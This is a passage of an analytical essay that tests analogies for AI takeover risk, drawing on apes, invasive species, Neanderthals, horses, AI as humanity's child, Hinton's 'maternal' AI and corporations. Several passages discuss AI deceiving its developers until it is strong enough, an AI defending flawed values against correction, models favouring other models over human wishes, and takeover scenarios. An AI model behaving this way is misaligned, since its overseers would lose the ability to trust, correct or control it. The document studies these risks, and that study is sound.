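Carlsmith's own estimate shows how little the comparison with apes can settle. He broke the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2070 into six claims and gave them probabilities of 65, 80, 40, 65, 40 and 95 per cent, each assuming the earlier claims are true. Multiplying them gives about 5 per cent. (In 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10 per cent.) The ape comparison bears most directly on the fifth claim, that AIs seeking power would disempower nearly everyone. If the comparison made that claim certain, the product would rise to about 13 per cent. The rest of the uncertainty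 concerns what AI people will build and what goals it will have.

The conclusion is also about control, and a species that controls another can treat it well or badly. In the Virunga mountains of central Africa, hunting and farming had reduced the mountain gorillas to about 250 by the early 1980s. Rangers, vets and money from tourism then helped them recover to about 600 by 2016. People controlled the gorillas' future throughout, but their aims changed.

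Russell still uses the comparison. According to NDTV's *On Risk From Superintelligence, Top AI Expert's Chimpanzee-Nukes Analogy* (2026), he said chimpanzees could not work out how humans might make them extinct, because they cannot begin to understand nuclear weapons. This is a good reply to someone who feels safe because they can't think of a way for an AI to win, but it isn't evidence that an AI would try to.

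### Bengio and colleagues on invasive species

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) ask whether people and AIs could live together by mutual agreement. They think invasive species may be a better comparison than predators and prey. A predator depends on its prey, so it cannot hunt the prey to extinction, and the two occupy different niches (ways of making a living). Developers, however, explicitly design AI to do what people do. Bengio and colleagues write that when an invader has large advantages, the native species tends to end up with a diminished role, if it survives at all.

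Biologists would question the contrast, since many of the worst invaders are predators. Introduced species cause extinctions much more often by preying on native species than by competing with them. The brown tree snake reached Guam around the time of the Second World War and wiped out most of the island's native forest birds. It did not need any particular bird, because it could also eat lizards and rats. Bengio and colleagues' better point is that nothing protects the weaker party once the stronger one can do without it.

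Introduced species also often fail to become invasive. In the 1990s, the ecologist Mark Williamson proposed a rough "tens rule" that about 10 per cent of introduced species become established and about 10 per cent of those become pests, or about 1 in 100 overall. Jeschke and Strayer (2005) tested a similar rule on the fish, mammals and birds that people had moved between Europe and North America. About half became established, and about half of those spread widely, or about 1 in 4 overall.

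Alien species can do severe harm. In 2023 the international biodiversity panel IPBES counted more than 37,000 established alien species, of which more than 3,500, or about 9 per cent, were harmful. It found that invasive species had contributed to 60 per cent of recorded extinctions, nearly always alongside other causes or on islands, where native species had often evolved without similar enemies.

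None of these percentages is a base rate for AI. Introduced species often fail because the climate doesn't suit them or because too few arrive to breed. Developers fit AI systems to the human economy before releasing them, and can run as many copies as their computers allow. Both differences make it easier for AI to become established, though not necessarily to do harm.

A standard model of competition, named after Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra, helps to show what sharing a niche involves. In a simple version where the natives have no effect on the newcomers, the native population settles at

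N = K − αM.

K is the number of natives the place could support without newcomers, and M is the number of newcomers. The overlap, α, is how much of the natives' resources one newcomer uses, compared with what one native uses. If K is 100 and M is 200, an overlap of 0.2 leaves 60 natives, and an overlap of 0.5 leaves none.

Overlap in this model means using the same resources, whereas Bengio and colleagues' argument starts from doing the same tasks. A program that drafts contracts does a lawyer's work but doesn't compete for her food. It may take her income, and how badly that hurts her depends on whether she has savings, a pension or other work. Job loss is therefore a less direct threat than the squirrels' competition for food.

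But in the model, even a small overlap may offer little protection if there are enough newcomers. With an overlap of only 0.01, 10,000 newcomers would leave no natives. That is a large number for squirrels but perhaps not for machines. If machines preferred cold, empty places, as Stock says they would, the overlap would be smaller, but their number would not be limited. If they kept multiplying, even a slight use of the land and energy that people need could add up.

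### What happened to the Neanderthals

Neanderthals are a closer match than gorillas in one respect, because they lived much as modern humans did and hunted many of the same animals. Their brains were about as large as ours. They disappeared from Europe about 40,000 years ago, after sharing the continent with modern humans for at least a few thousand years.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whom AI Impacts quotes, asks why the Neanderthals didn't flick humanity's "off switch". He answers that humans are intelligent adversaries who can anticipate threats. This assumes that Neanderthals lost a contest of intelligence, which is only one of several explanations. Modern humans may have had better tools or larger networks of allies. The climate was also changing sharply, and Neanderthals were few and scattered.

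Two modelling studies show that a contest with modern humans may not be needed to explain the Neanderthals' disappearance. Vaesen and colleagues (2019) simulated Neanderthal populations of 50 to 5,000 with no modern humans present. Inbreeding, difficulty finding mates and random swings in births and deaths could together end populations of every size within 10,000 years. Kolodny and Feldman (2017) included modern humans but gave neither group any advantage. Modern humans still eventually took over, because migrants kept arriving from Africa. These models show only what could have happened, and a real advantage may well have sped up the process.

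The second model suggests that a party can lose its place to newcomers who are no better than it is, if they keep arriving. This would matter even if AI progress stalled near human level.

The Neanderthals also partly merged with the modern humans who replaced them. Most people with ancestry from outside Africa get about 2 per cent of their DNA from Neanderthals. If 7 billion people carry that share, they have as much Neanderthal DNA between them as 140 million Neanderthals would have had. This is far more than existed when Neanderthals were alive, since there were probably never more than some tens of thousands of them at once. But no Neanderthal group has lived or made decisions for 40,000 years, so anyone who hopes that humanity will "live on" in AI should say what they expect to survive.

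The case therefore shows competition, merger or both, in proportions that nobody has been able to establish.

### Horses and the engine

Working horses lost their role to machines that did not need horses or eat their food. In 1983 the economist Wassily Leontief suggested that human labour might lose its importance in the same way.

Machines at first created more work for horses. The United States had about 4.3 million horses and mules in 1840, when railways were new. Trains took over long journeys, but horses were still needed to carry goods to and from the stations, and farming was spreading west. By 1920 their number had grown almost sixfold. Then engines became small and cheap enough to do the remaining work. American farmers had roughly 250,000 tractors in 1920 and 4.7 million in 1960.

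The number of horses and mules fell by about 5 per cent a year over those forty years, from 25 million to 3 million. Farmers had used about 90 million acres, around a quarter of the country's harvested cropland, to grow feed for these animals, and they switched most of that land to other crops. The American Horse Council estimated in 2023 that the country had about 6.6 million horses, though its figure includes many that the older farm counts left out.

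The horse and the tractor competed for a role, but the decision belonged to a third party, the farmer who owned both and stopped paying for the horse. The comparison with people is strong for wages. Demand for horses rose for eighty years before it collapsed, so an economist who sees AI increasing the demand for human workers today can't conclude that it always will.

The analogy with horses is a weaker guide to whether people would survive, because horses owned no property. People own land and companies, and in many countries they can vote to tax machines and share the proceeds. They could lose their jobs and still live well, as long as they kept their property and political power. This leaves open whether institutions would keep serving people who were no longer needed.

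### People who expect or welcome succession

Some people think humanity should give way to AI. Hans Moravec, a roboticist, described intelligent machines as humanity's "mind children" and thought people should bow out when they could no longer contribute. Richard Sutton, who won the Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning (training by reward), urged people in his 2023 talk "AI Succession" to prepare for the change and not resist it.

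Moravec expected succession because of competition. In *Robot* (1999) he wrote that species almost never survive encounters with superior competitors. As an example, he said that after a land bridge joined North and South America, northern mammals displaced nearly all the southern marsupials within a few thousand years. He expected robot industries in a completely free market to bid up the price of land and energy until people could not afford to live. He thought governments could delay this by taxing the robots' output, and people might live very comfortably on the proceeds for a long time.

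The mammals are a weaker example than Moravec thought. Palaeontologists now describe an exchange that lasted millions of years, in which armadillos, opossums and giant ground sloths moved north. Some of South America's native hoofed mammals survived until about the end of the last ice age. The northern mammals did better overall, but Moravec's "almost never" is too strong.

Sutton argued on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in September 2025 that succession, to AI or to people enhanced by it, is inevitable. He reasoned that nobody speaks for humanity as a whole, that researchers will eventually discover how intelligence works and won't stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent beings will in time gain resources and power.

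The last step of this argument is close to premise 2 of the ape argument, so it has the same weaknesses. The first step is also weaker than it seems, because countries have agreed to restrict some technologies, such as the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, without a world government. AI is harder to restrict because it is far more profitable and has no equally good substitute, but that does not make restricting it impossible.

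Even if succession were inevitable, it would not follow that people should welcome it, just as the certainty of death does not make medicine pointless. Sutton also argues on moral grounds that people should take pride in having produced greater minds and have no good reason to keep them subservient. A critic can accept that AIs might one day matter morally and still ask what these particular successors would be like. Bostrom has imagined a future full of economic and technological marvels with no conscious being left to enjoy them. If the successors felt nothing, or wanted only to fill the world with something pointless, their intelligence would not make up for the loss. A thoughtful supporter of succession therefore needs some control over what AIs come to value, as its opponents do.

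Consent is a further problem. Carlsmith does not assume that people should always keep power, but he wants to avoid uncontrolled AIs taking it from them. A handover that people had discussed and accepted would differ from one that a few developers made on everyone's behalf. Bengio and colleagues warn that some individuals want AI to replace humanity and might deliberately give it a drive to preserve itself. For everyone else, that would be closer to conquest than to succession.

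In a passage that AI Impacts reproduces, Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, argues that two species that both want to be dominant will come into conflict, so a merger between humans and AI is probably the best case. His idea of a merger ranges from electrodes in the brain to a close friendship with a chatbot. But friends still have separate interests, and the conflict would remain for anyone who declined the electrodes.

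### The relevant difference between gorillas and people

The table applies the relevance procedure to the ape argument. The assumed mechanism is that a more capable newcomer uses what the older party needs and meets no effective resistance.

| Condition | Gorillas and humans | People and a superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| The newcomer plans far better and has far better technology | Present | Present by definition |
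| It wants land or resources that the older party uses | Present | Unknown |
| It cares too little about the older party to hold back | Present for most of history, less so now | Unknown |
| The older party cannot foresee the danger or organise against it | Present | Partly absent, since people can discuss it but disagree |
| The older party had no influence over what the newcomer became | Present | Absent |

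The relevant difference, shown in the last row, is that people design AI and choose its traits, whereas gorillas did neither with humans. Carlsmith regards this as a more important weakness in the argument than the mice, and makes the same concession about aliens in *Gentleness and the artificial Other* (2024): "we get to build the aliens in question". The difference also applies to the analogies with Neanderthals and with most invasive species, which arrived as stowaways or escaped.

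How much it matters that people design the newcomer depends on whether they can also design its goals. In 1935 officials brought about a hundred cane toads to Queensland to eat the beetles that were damaging sugar cane. They could choose the species but could not control what it ate. The toads ate other things, did little to the beetles and spread across northern Australia, poisoning native predators.

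Developers have more control than that, because they train an AI's behaviour directly. But training rewards what a system does, and several different goals can produce the same behaviour while developers are watching. Carlsmith compares this to natural selection, which favoured people who left many descendants but produced people who enjoy sex and use contraception. Bengio and colleagues add that a capable AI with the wrong goals would have a reason to act as if it had the right ones until it was strong enough to stop pretending. The tests that led OpenAI to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra also showed it to be deceptive, according to The Information's *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible* (2026). The ability to test an AI is a real difference between the two cases, since nobody could have tested early humans on the gorillas' behalf, but these tests revealed a goal that the designers had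 not managed to control.

Russell thinks developers could solve the problem by changing what they ask machines to do. In Scientific American's *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?* (2016), he proposed that a machine should aim only to realise human values while being uncertain what they are. Suppose a robot can take an action that has an 80 per cent chance of benefiting people by 10 and a 20 per cent chance of harming them by 20. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20, or 4. If the robot first lets a person switch it off, and the person does so only when the action would be harmful, the expected value rises to 0.8 × 10, or 8, so the robot does better by leaving the switch alone.

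That advantage disappears if the robot becomes certain that it knows best, and shrinks if people often press the switch by mistake. The proposal also assumes that developers can give a machine this aim, which remains unproven.

Control over design can even make competition more likely, because companies want machines that can do everything their employees do and choose AI systems' traits accordingly. This is why Bengio and colleagues' invader fits the human niche so well. Gorillas, by contrast, had no reason to want a cleverer ape that could do everything gorillas do.

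## Parents and children

Parents deliberately raise the people who will succeed them, whereas gorillas had no say in what humans became. In that respect, parenthood is a closer match for a species that builds AI. It is also one of the few relations in which a much stronger party regularly gives up sleep, money and years of effort for a weaker one.

Some writers treat people as the parents and AI as the child who grows up and takes over, while others want AI to be the parent and people the small children it looks after. Evidence for one version may have little bearing on the other, because a grown daughter's reasons for not overpowering her elderly father differ from a mother's reasons for not overpowering her baby.

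### AI as humanity's child

The economist Robin Hanson, who debated Yudkowsky about how fast AI could improve, has long regarded AIs as our descendants. In a reply to two researchers who had warned about AI, reprinted as *2012 Robin Hanson comment on “Intelligence Explosion”*, he argued that their worries depended little on how artificial our descendants would be. Every generation is replaced by a later one with somewhat different values, and faster change makes the difference larger.

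He went further in *AIs will be our mind children* (2023), an essay for Quillette. He wrote that people have evolved to fear strange and powerful rivals, but that future AIs are "literally our descendants" rather than competing aliens. He called it a huge evolutionary mistake to fight one's descendants because they seem strange.

AIs can literally be humanity's children only if culture counts as inheritance, because they carry no human genes. People already have biological children, who inherit both genes and culture and could lose out to AIs. Natural selection gives no reason to favour AIs over these children. It is also a poor guide to what people should want, since by its standard adopting a stranger's baby would usually be a mistake.

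In September 2026 Hanson wrote a blog post about "othering", which means treating outsiders as less than fully human and naturally dangerous. He thinks many people now do this to AIs when they claim that we couldn't trust an AI to live among us unless we had completely enslaved it. He says adults also see small children as uncivilised, but discipline them with love and expect them to join civilisation in time. He expects the same of AIs. He thinks culture is what makes humans unusually good at living together, and that people are passing that culture on to AIs.

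Hanson compares the fear of free AIs with the fear of freeing American slaves. Slaveholders often claimed, wrongly, that freed people would kill them all. About four million people gained their freedom by 1865, and white mobs committed much of the worst violence of the following years by attacking them, as in Memphis and New Orleans in 1866. This is a good reason to distrust anyone who calls a whole group naturally murderous, especially someone who profits from keeping that group captive.

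The comparison is weaker as a forecast. Slaves made up about one in eight Americans in 1860 and had few weapons and little property, so their former owners' safety never depended only on the freed people's goodwill. Owners could also have learned from the nearly half a million free Black Americans who already lived peacefully around them. But a superintelligence might be stronger than everyone else, and nobody has seen how a free one behaves.

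Defenders of slavery constantly cited the killings in newly independent Haiti in 1804, when its ruler, Jean-Jacques Dessalines, had most of the remaining French colonists killed after a brutal war against an army that France had sent to retake the colony. Hanson allows for something like this when he warns that people treated as barbarians may start to behave like barbarians, at least for a time. If this is also true of AIs, very harsh control could add to the danger. But humanity might not survive even a short period of revenge by a superintelligence.

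### Why upbringing may not be enough

One reader of the post objected that children can't become unimaginably smarter than their parents. A grown son may outwit his ageing mother, but he can't outwit every other adult, and if he robs her he still faces the police, the courts and the rest of his family. Societies can therefore cope with some children who turn out badly, but they might not cope with one who was more capable than all the adults together.

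Children also inherit a human nature, and teaching depends on it. In 1931 the psychologists Winthrop and Luella Kellogg took a seven-month-old chimpanzee called Gua into their home and raised her with their baby son Donald, treating the two as similarly as they could. Gua learned to eat with a spoon and at first responded to spoken requests better than Donald did. But she never learned to talk, while Donald began to copy her food barks. The Kelloggs ended the experiment after nine months.

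Unlike Gua, AI systems learn human language very well. It is less clear whether they also acquire the concern for others that children seem to have from an early age. In 2006 the psychologists Felix Warneken and Michael Tomasello reported that most of the 18-month-olds they tested helped a stranger who had dropped something out of reach, without praise or reward. Hanson could reply that these toddlers had already spent 18 months among helpful adults. Even so, an AI learns from the same culture without the human brain that the toddlers had.

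Another reader pointed out that people have an advantage parents have never had over their children, because developers can choose to some extent what an AI wants. The best-known proposal for using this power puts AI in the role of the parent.

### Hinton's proposal for AI mothers

At a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, proposed building "maternal instincts" into AIs so that they would still care about people once they were more powerful. According to Egan, in *The ‘godfather of AI’ reveals the only way humanity can survive*, Hinton said that keeping AIs submissive would not work because they would be much smarter than us and would find ways round any restraint. He said the only example we have of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one is a baby controlling its mother. He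 admitted that he didn't know how to build such instincts technically.

In the same speech, he warned that AIs might one day control people as easily as an adult can bribe a three-year-old with candy. The gap in ability is the same in both of his examples, so his proposal depends entirely on what the adult wants.

Hinton later added, at a Toronto conference in 2026, that AIs should care more about us than about themselves. According to one of his slides, quoted in BetaKit's *AI godfather Geoffrey Hinton says we must convince AI that it’s our mother*, such AIs would want people to be happy and to realise "their full but rather limited potential". He called the proposal "the best I can do here, so far". In August he said that people might manage it "because we're still in control" (Egan, 2026, *Godfather of AI*).

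In a talk in Tenerife that October, he considered whether an AI that could rewrite its own code would keep caring about people. According to ABC Color's *¿Y si el futuro de la IA es ser como una madre* (2026), he argued that a mother may wish she could sleep when her baby cries, but would not want to lose the instinct that wakes her, because she knows the baby would suffer. An AI that cared about people would keep its concern for the same reason.

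This argument is reasonable for an AI that already cares in the right way, since anyone who judges a change by their present aims will usually reject one that defeats those aims. But it applies equally to an AI with a slightly wrong idea of care. That AI would protect its mistake, and could see people's attempts to correct it as a threat to the people it was looking after.

In Vienna a few days later, Hinton said that developers now train AI on everything, so it can take on different personalities, including those of psychopaths. They then use human feedback to suppress the bad tendencies, which he compares in News.at's *Nobelpreisträger Hinton* to covering a rusty car with attractive paint. He would instead show an AI only carefully chosen examples of good behaviour until it had learned enough to recognise bad behaviour.

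There is some evidence that a little narrow training can undo much of a model's earlier good behaviour. In 2025 Betley and colleagues gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, extra training on 6,000 examples of computer code with hidden security flaws. It then gave harmful answers to about 20 per cent of a set of unrelated questions, including that AIs should enslave humans. This doesn't show that Hinton's order of teaching would work better, but researchers could test that by training similar models in both ways and then trying to corrupt them.

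### Rogue mothers

Hinton accepts that some AIs might lack maternal care. He said in Vienna that people probably could not control those AIs, but that the other superintelligent mothers perhaps could.

Suppose 100 AI mothers each have a 1 per cent chance of losing their concern for people. If their failures are independent, the chance that at least one fails is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. But in those cases usually only one or two would fail, leaving 98 or 99 to restrain them.

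Now suppose that all 100 are copies of one model and share its flaws. The chance of any failure falls to 1 per cent, but if one fails, they all do, and none is left to protect anybody. Human mothers differ in genes and upbringing, so they don't all fail at once. AI companies usually run many copies of a few models, which makes Hinton's backup less reliable than it sounds.

### What makes parents care

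The biologist W. D. Hamilton gave the standard evolutionary explanation in 1964. A gene that makes an animal help another can spread when

rB > C.

C is the number of offspring the helper loses by helping, and B is the number the other animal gains. Relatedness, r, is roughly the chance that the two share a given gene because they inherited it from a common source. It is one half for a mother and her child, so maternal care can spread if the child gains more than twice what the mother loses.

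Sina's *图灵奖和诺奖双料得主辛顿绝望改口* (2026), a Chinese article about Hinton's proposal, points out that genetic relatedness, the r in Hamilton's rule, is zero between a human and a machine, and concludes that an AI would have no inner motive to make sacrifices for people. That conclusion goes too far, because Hamilton's rule explains how natural selection could produce care, but not whom an animal will care for once it has the instinct. Adoptive parents love children who share no recent ancestors with them, and reed warblers feed cuckoo chicks. An AI's designers could also try to install care directly.

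Hamilton's rule may matter more after the AI is in use. If AIs competed for computers and energy, those that used less of them to help people would have more left for copying themselves. With r at zero, kin selection would not favour the AIs that helped more, so people or other AIs would have to keep selecting them.

The warblers also show how an instinct can fail to serve its purpose. They respond to an open mouth and to begging calls, and a single cuckoo chick calls about as fast as a whole brood of warblers. They keep feeding it even though it has pushed their own eggs out of the nest. Similarly, developers can only train an AI on signs of human well-being, such as what people say and do. A much more capable AI might find something that produces those signs better than healthy, free people do.

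In mammals, hormones help to start maternal care. Female rats that have never given birth usually avoid or attack newborn pups, whereas a new mother looks after hers at once. Contact with pups can also start this care. In 1967 the psychologist Jay Rosenblatt reported that virgin females, and even males, began to care for pups after living with them for about a week.

In *The “Godfather of AI” Has a Bizarre Plan to Save Humanity*, Harrison Dupré doubts that there is a "maternal instinct" to copy, because many women feel no immediate bond with their baby and develop one over time. Her criticism of Hinton's wording is fair, but it may help his proposal, because care that mothers learn seems easier to teach than care that arises automatically. However, evolution has prepared the brains of both rats and people to learn this care.

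A human child needs care for well over a decade, which gives the bond with its parents time to form, and the parents may later need help from the same child. Norms and laws support this care when affection is weak. Neglecting a child is a crime in most countries, and since 1995 Singapore has allowed people over 60 who can't support themselves to claim maintenance from their children. Hinton mentioned social pressure on mothers in his first speech, though his later accounts rely mainly on instinct.

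### How often family care fails

Despite all these causes, many families treat their weakest members badly. The World Health Organization estimates that about one in six people aged 60 or over suffered abuse in the community during the past year. The figure includes psychological, financial, physical and sexual abuse as well as neglect. In nursing homes and similar institutions, two in three staff reported abusing a resident in the past year.

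The organisation estimates that six in ten children under five, or about 400 million, regularly suffer physical punishment or psychological violence from parents and other carers. This broad measure includes shouting as well as beating, and many of the parents involved would sincerely say that they love their children.

The figures for older people are relevant to the hope that a grown AI would look after its makers, and those for children to Hinton's hope for a caring AI parent. Neither is a base rate for AI. The estimate for older people also includes abuse by spouses, other relatives and anyone else they had reason to trust, so it does not show how often grown children abuse their parents.

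Parents can also care about a child and still stop looking after it when food is short or another child needs the food more. In several European cities in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, poor parents, many of them married, left babies at foundling homes in great numbers, although a large share died there. An AI under pressure from rivals could face similar choices. This is presumably why Hinton wants it to care more about people than about itself, though few human parents would always meet that standard.

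### Which causes could developers reproduce?

The mechanism in families combines several causes, and the table sets out which of them could also operate in a superintelligence.

| Cause of care in families | In a superintelligence |
|---|---|
| Shared genes | Absent, though designers might install the concern that kinship produced |
| Hormones and a brain ready to bond | Absent. It is unknown whether training can produce something that does the same work |
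| Years of contact and dependence | Partly present. AIs deal with people constantly, but may stop depending on them |
| Norms of care | Developers can teach them, but an AI may know a norm without caring about it |
| Law and social pressure | Present only if someone is strong enough to enforce them, perhaps other AIs |

Parents who feel little affection may still behave decently because of their neighbours or the law, and a child whose parents fail may have grandparents or teachers. A superintelligence without equals would have no such checks or substitutes, so its treatment of humans would depend almost entirely on its training. The word "maternal" describes what developers should aim for but is not evidence that they can achieve it. IBTimes UK's *AI Godfather Geoffrey Hinton Warns Humanity Is 'Toast'* (2026) notes that researchers have no reliable method for making a superintelligence consistently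 put human safety first. As with breeding dogs for tameness, a forecaster still has to ask whether good behaviour in training would last.

A superintelligence might instead conclude that it owed its makers something. In *Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI Development*, Van Belle (2026) considers how a sentient superintelligence might judge people, and names the duties between parents and children as one of several partial analogies. He proposes eight principles such an AI might hold and gives a confidence level for each, but stresses that the levels are subjective and that there is no empirical evidence for the principles.

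Van Belle has low confidence that a superintelligence would favour its "bloodline". He thinks care for offspring comes from biological evolution, and care for parents from societies in which old people passed on useful knowledge. An artificial mind might have neither background, so its makers probably could not claim special treatment for having made it. He adds that some current AI models seem to put preserving other models above what people want, so if AIs develop family loyalty, it may be to each other.

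He has more confidence in a principle he calls "recurprocity", which holds that a superintelligence might treat people well because it hopes that its own, more capable successor will treat it well. Adults sometimes look after their parents in the hope that their own children will do the same for them. But the AI would need to expect a successor and have some reason to think the successor would follow its example. An AI that planned to improve itself indefinitely might not expect a successor.

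Van Belle also suggests that a superintelligence could judge humanity by its record, including how people developed AI and what they used it for. This differs from claiming that it would owe people gratitude for its existence. Grown children often make this distinction, and may feel little duty to a parent who treated them badly.

### Care without self-government

A baby controls its mother in a narrow sense. Its crying can get her out of bed, but the baby doesn't decide where the family lives, what it eats or when it sees a doctor. If a superintelligence responded to people that way, they might be safe and comfortable without governing themselves.

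Hinton seems to accept much of this. According to *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026), he said in September 2026 that a very benevolent superintelligence would push people aside only when its task required it. But he added that an AI so much smarter than us would often take control anyway, "because that's the way to get stuff done". His proposal is therefore mainly a plan for survival and welfare.

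Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist and longtime friend of Hinton's, rejected his proposal the day after he first made it. She told Egan that it was the wrong way to frame the problem and that nobody should have to give up their dignity. She called for AI that preserves human agency. A critic whom Sina quotes asked what would happen when an AI took away people's decisions in order to protect them. For example, a mother may forbid her son to ride a motorcycle because she thinks it is too dangerous, and she may be right about the danger.

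Parents can justify such rules partly because the rules are temporary. Children learn to judge risks for themselves, and in most countries parents lose their legal authority when a child turns 18. Adults would not outgrow a superintelligence in this way. If it had authority over them because it was wiser, that authority would have no natural end, and the gap in wisdom might keep widening.

Guardianship of adults is a closer comparison on this point. In 2008 a California court placed the singer Britney Spears under a conservatorship, which gave her father and others control of her money and much of her private life. She went on recording and performing for years but could not end the arrangement herself. A judge ended it in 2021, after she told the court it was abusive. People under the care of a superintelligence might have no outside court with the power to release them.

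Some countries now offer adults who need help a less restrictive arrangement called supported decision-making. A supporter explains the options and their likely results, but the adult keeps the legal right to choose, even badly. Emmett Shear, who briefly ran OpenAI, favours something closer to this for AI. At the conference where Hinton first spoke of AI mothers, Shear said it would be smarter to build collaborative relationships with AI than to try to instil human values in it.

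A superintelligence could in principle combine a parent's concern with a supporter's restraint. Developers would have to train it to let people make some decisions it could make better, and to accept that those people would sometimes suffer as a result. Many parents find this hard even with a child who is nearly their equal.

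## Corporations and states

Most people get their wages, water and legal rights from organisations that feel no affection for them. These organisations can design an airliner or fight a war, which no individual could do alone. They can also pursue goals that none of their members hold. An oil company may keep raising output even if every employee worries about the climate. People have lived among such organisations for centuries, often with rising incomes and longer lives. Comparing superintelligent AI to them can therefore reassure someone who doubts that an AI would care for people as a parent does, but several writers have used the comparison as a warning.

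### Cotra, Chiang and Runciman

Cotra brought up corporations in the same 80,000 Hours podcast interview as her chimpanzee comparison. The host asked why she worried about AI models when people aren't scared of the economy rebelling against them. She replied that many people are, and that she had some sympathy with them. She then suggested that corporations might be a better comparison than the whole economy, because they consist of people but often pursue something other than a simple average of what those people want.

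She still found the economy much less frightening than AI, because people understand it better and it has changed more slowly. The host added that a person in 1500 knew very little about what causes inflation but could reasonably expect next year's economy to resemble this year's, since it had changed only gradually for a thousand years. AI developers, by contrast, keep producing new systems that nobody fully understands. People's good experience of corporations may therefore depend partly on the time they had to adjust to them.

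Elon Musk had imagined a strawberry-picking AI that ends up covering the world in strawberry fields. In a 2017 essay for BuzzFeed News, *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear*, the science fiction writer Ted Chiang compared this AI to a technology company, which grows as fast as it can and tries to destroy its competitors. He suspected that people in the industry found the story convincing because they assumed any superintelligence would act as their own companies did. He also said that the people who run companies can presumably see the harm they do, but capitalism doesn't reward them for using that ability.

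Chiang's diagnosis may explain why the strawberry story appeals to executives, but it doesn't show that the story is wrong. The same companies train AI and could reward it for the behaviour he dislikes.

In *The Handover* (2023), the political theorist David Runciman treats states and corporations as an earlier kind of artificial agent. He starts from Thomas Hobbes's 1651 description of the state as an artificial man. Modern states and corporations make decisions, own property and outlive their members, and Runciman thinks their spread changed human life as much as AI might. They helped reduce poverty and disease but also made world wars possible. He expects humanity's future to depend less on how individuals get on with AI than on how states and corporations use it.

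### Grace's argument about corporations

Katja Grace turned the comparison into an objection in AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022). The argument she was criticising has roughly three steps:

1. People will build AIs that are more capable than humans and pursue goals.
2. Those goals will probably differ enough from human goals to make the AIs' preferred future about as bad as an empty universe.
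3. Such AIs would be able to take control of the future, so the future will probably be very bad.

Grace took the argument that AI threatens humanity and replaced "AI" with "corporation" throughout. Corporations pursue goals, seek power and can do far more than an individual. Nobody knows how to give them exactly the goals society wants, and a company that only maximises revenue could do more harm as it gains influence. If the original argument were sound as it stands, it seems that corporations should also be about to destroy humanity. She accepts that corporations cause real problems, but says people don't generally consider those problems existential threats.

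She anticipated the reply that corporations are less dangerous because they consist of people, or because they aren't intelligent or coherent enough. In that case, she wrote, the argument about AI has to mention those differences, so that it applies to AI and not to corporations. This is a fair demand, because a forecaster who says only that capable agents with imperfect goals cause catastrophes has left out whatever has prevented companies from causing one.

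Carlsmith counts companies and nations as human agents but doesn't consider them harmless. They can do much more than an individual, especially on tasks they can divide among many people, but human abilities still limit them and human values partly guide them. A corporation with no humans in it would lack both restraints.

In 1999 Garry Kasparov, then world chess champion, played a game over the internet against more than 50,000 people, who voted on each move with advice from several strong young players. He won after 62 moves. A large group can check more possibilities than one person, but in chess somebody still has to understand the position, and adding voters doesn't give the group a better mind than that of its best member. A company faces the same limit when it needs a single very good idea, but it could exceed that limit by using an AI that thinks better than any of its employees.

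In *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, Jenner and Treutlein (2022) add that a company employs only a small part of humanity and has no clear way to become more powerful than the rest. Its employees also want different things, which makes them hard to coordinate. Copies of one AI might have the same goals and cooperate more easily.

States fit this reply less well, because some of them are much more powerful than any company. In the mid-1980s the world's nuclear powers, mainly the United States and the Soviet Union, had about 70,000 warheads between them. Eight decades without a nuclear war can't show that the risk was small. Human organisations in general therefore don't prove that powerful artificial agents are safe.

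Human values do not always guide organisations. Tobacco companies employed ordinary people, yet spent decades using their money to influence governments and public opinion. The writer Dominic Leggett argues that where regulation is weak, a company may even have a legal duty to harm people if that serves its shareholders. Employees' consciences are not enough to prevent such harm. But even a tobacco company needs people to grow its crop, work in its factories and buy its cigarettes.

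### Why organisations respond to people

A firm without workers or customers goes bankrupt, and a state without taxpayers or soldiers can't pay its officials or defend its borders. People can therefore punish an organisation by withdrawing something it needs. Workers strike, customers buy elsewhere, taxpayers hide their income and soldiers refuse to fight. This gives organisations a reason to keep people reasonably content, even if nobody in charge cares about them.

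A hypothetical example shows how this restrains a ruler. Suppose his government collects 100 units of revenue a year, 60 of them from workers' taxes. He could keep an extra 10 units for himself by cancelling elections, but workers would respond with strikes that halve their taxes and cost him 30, so he holds the elections. If workers supplied only 10 units, the same strikes would cost him 5, and he would gain by cancelling elections even though his character was the same.

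Governments have often given people more rights when they needed more from them. Being needed gives people bargaining power, though they may still get poor terms. Britain extended the vote in 1918, near the end of a war in which millions of men had served, and the electorate grew from about 8 million to 21 million. Politicians found it hard to deny the vote to men who had fought. But most of the women who had worked in munitions factories were under 30 and had to wait until 1928 for the vote.

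Soldiers and police can also restrain a state by refusing to carry out orders. On 9 October 1989, about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig against the East German government. Thousands of armed police, soldiers and militiamen were waiting, but they did not attack. Local officials had hesitated, and some of the militiamen did not want to fight their neighbours. The Berlin Wall opened a month later. In Beijing four months before the march, the army had obeyed orders and killed hundreds or possibly thousands of people, so this restraint isn't dependable either.

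### States that live from oil

If being needed protects people, governments that need their citizens less should treat them worse or give them less say. Oil states are one test of this, because a government can earn money from oil without relying on most citizens' work or taxes. Political scientists call a state funded largely by such income a rentier state.

The political scientist Michael Ross ran the best-known test in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001). He used data on 113 states from 1971 to 1997 and scored each government from 0 to 10 for democracy. He measured dependence on oil as the value of fuel exports relative to the size of the economy. He also controlled for income, the Muslim share of the population, membership of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and how democratic the state had been five years earlier.

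States that relied more on oil exports tended to be less democratic, even outside the Middle East. Ross estimates that a state as reliant on oil as Angola, Nigeria or Kuwait was in 1995 would lose about 1.5 points on the democracy scale because of its oil. Exports of other minerals had a similar effect, but farm exports did not. This fits the idea that dependence on people matters, since farming usually needs many more workers than oil extraction does.

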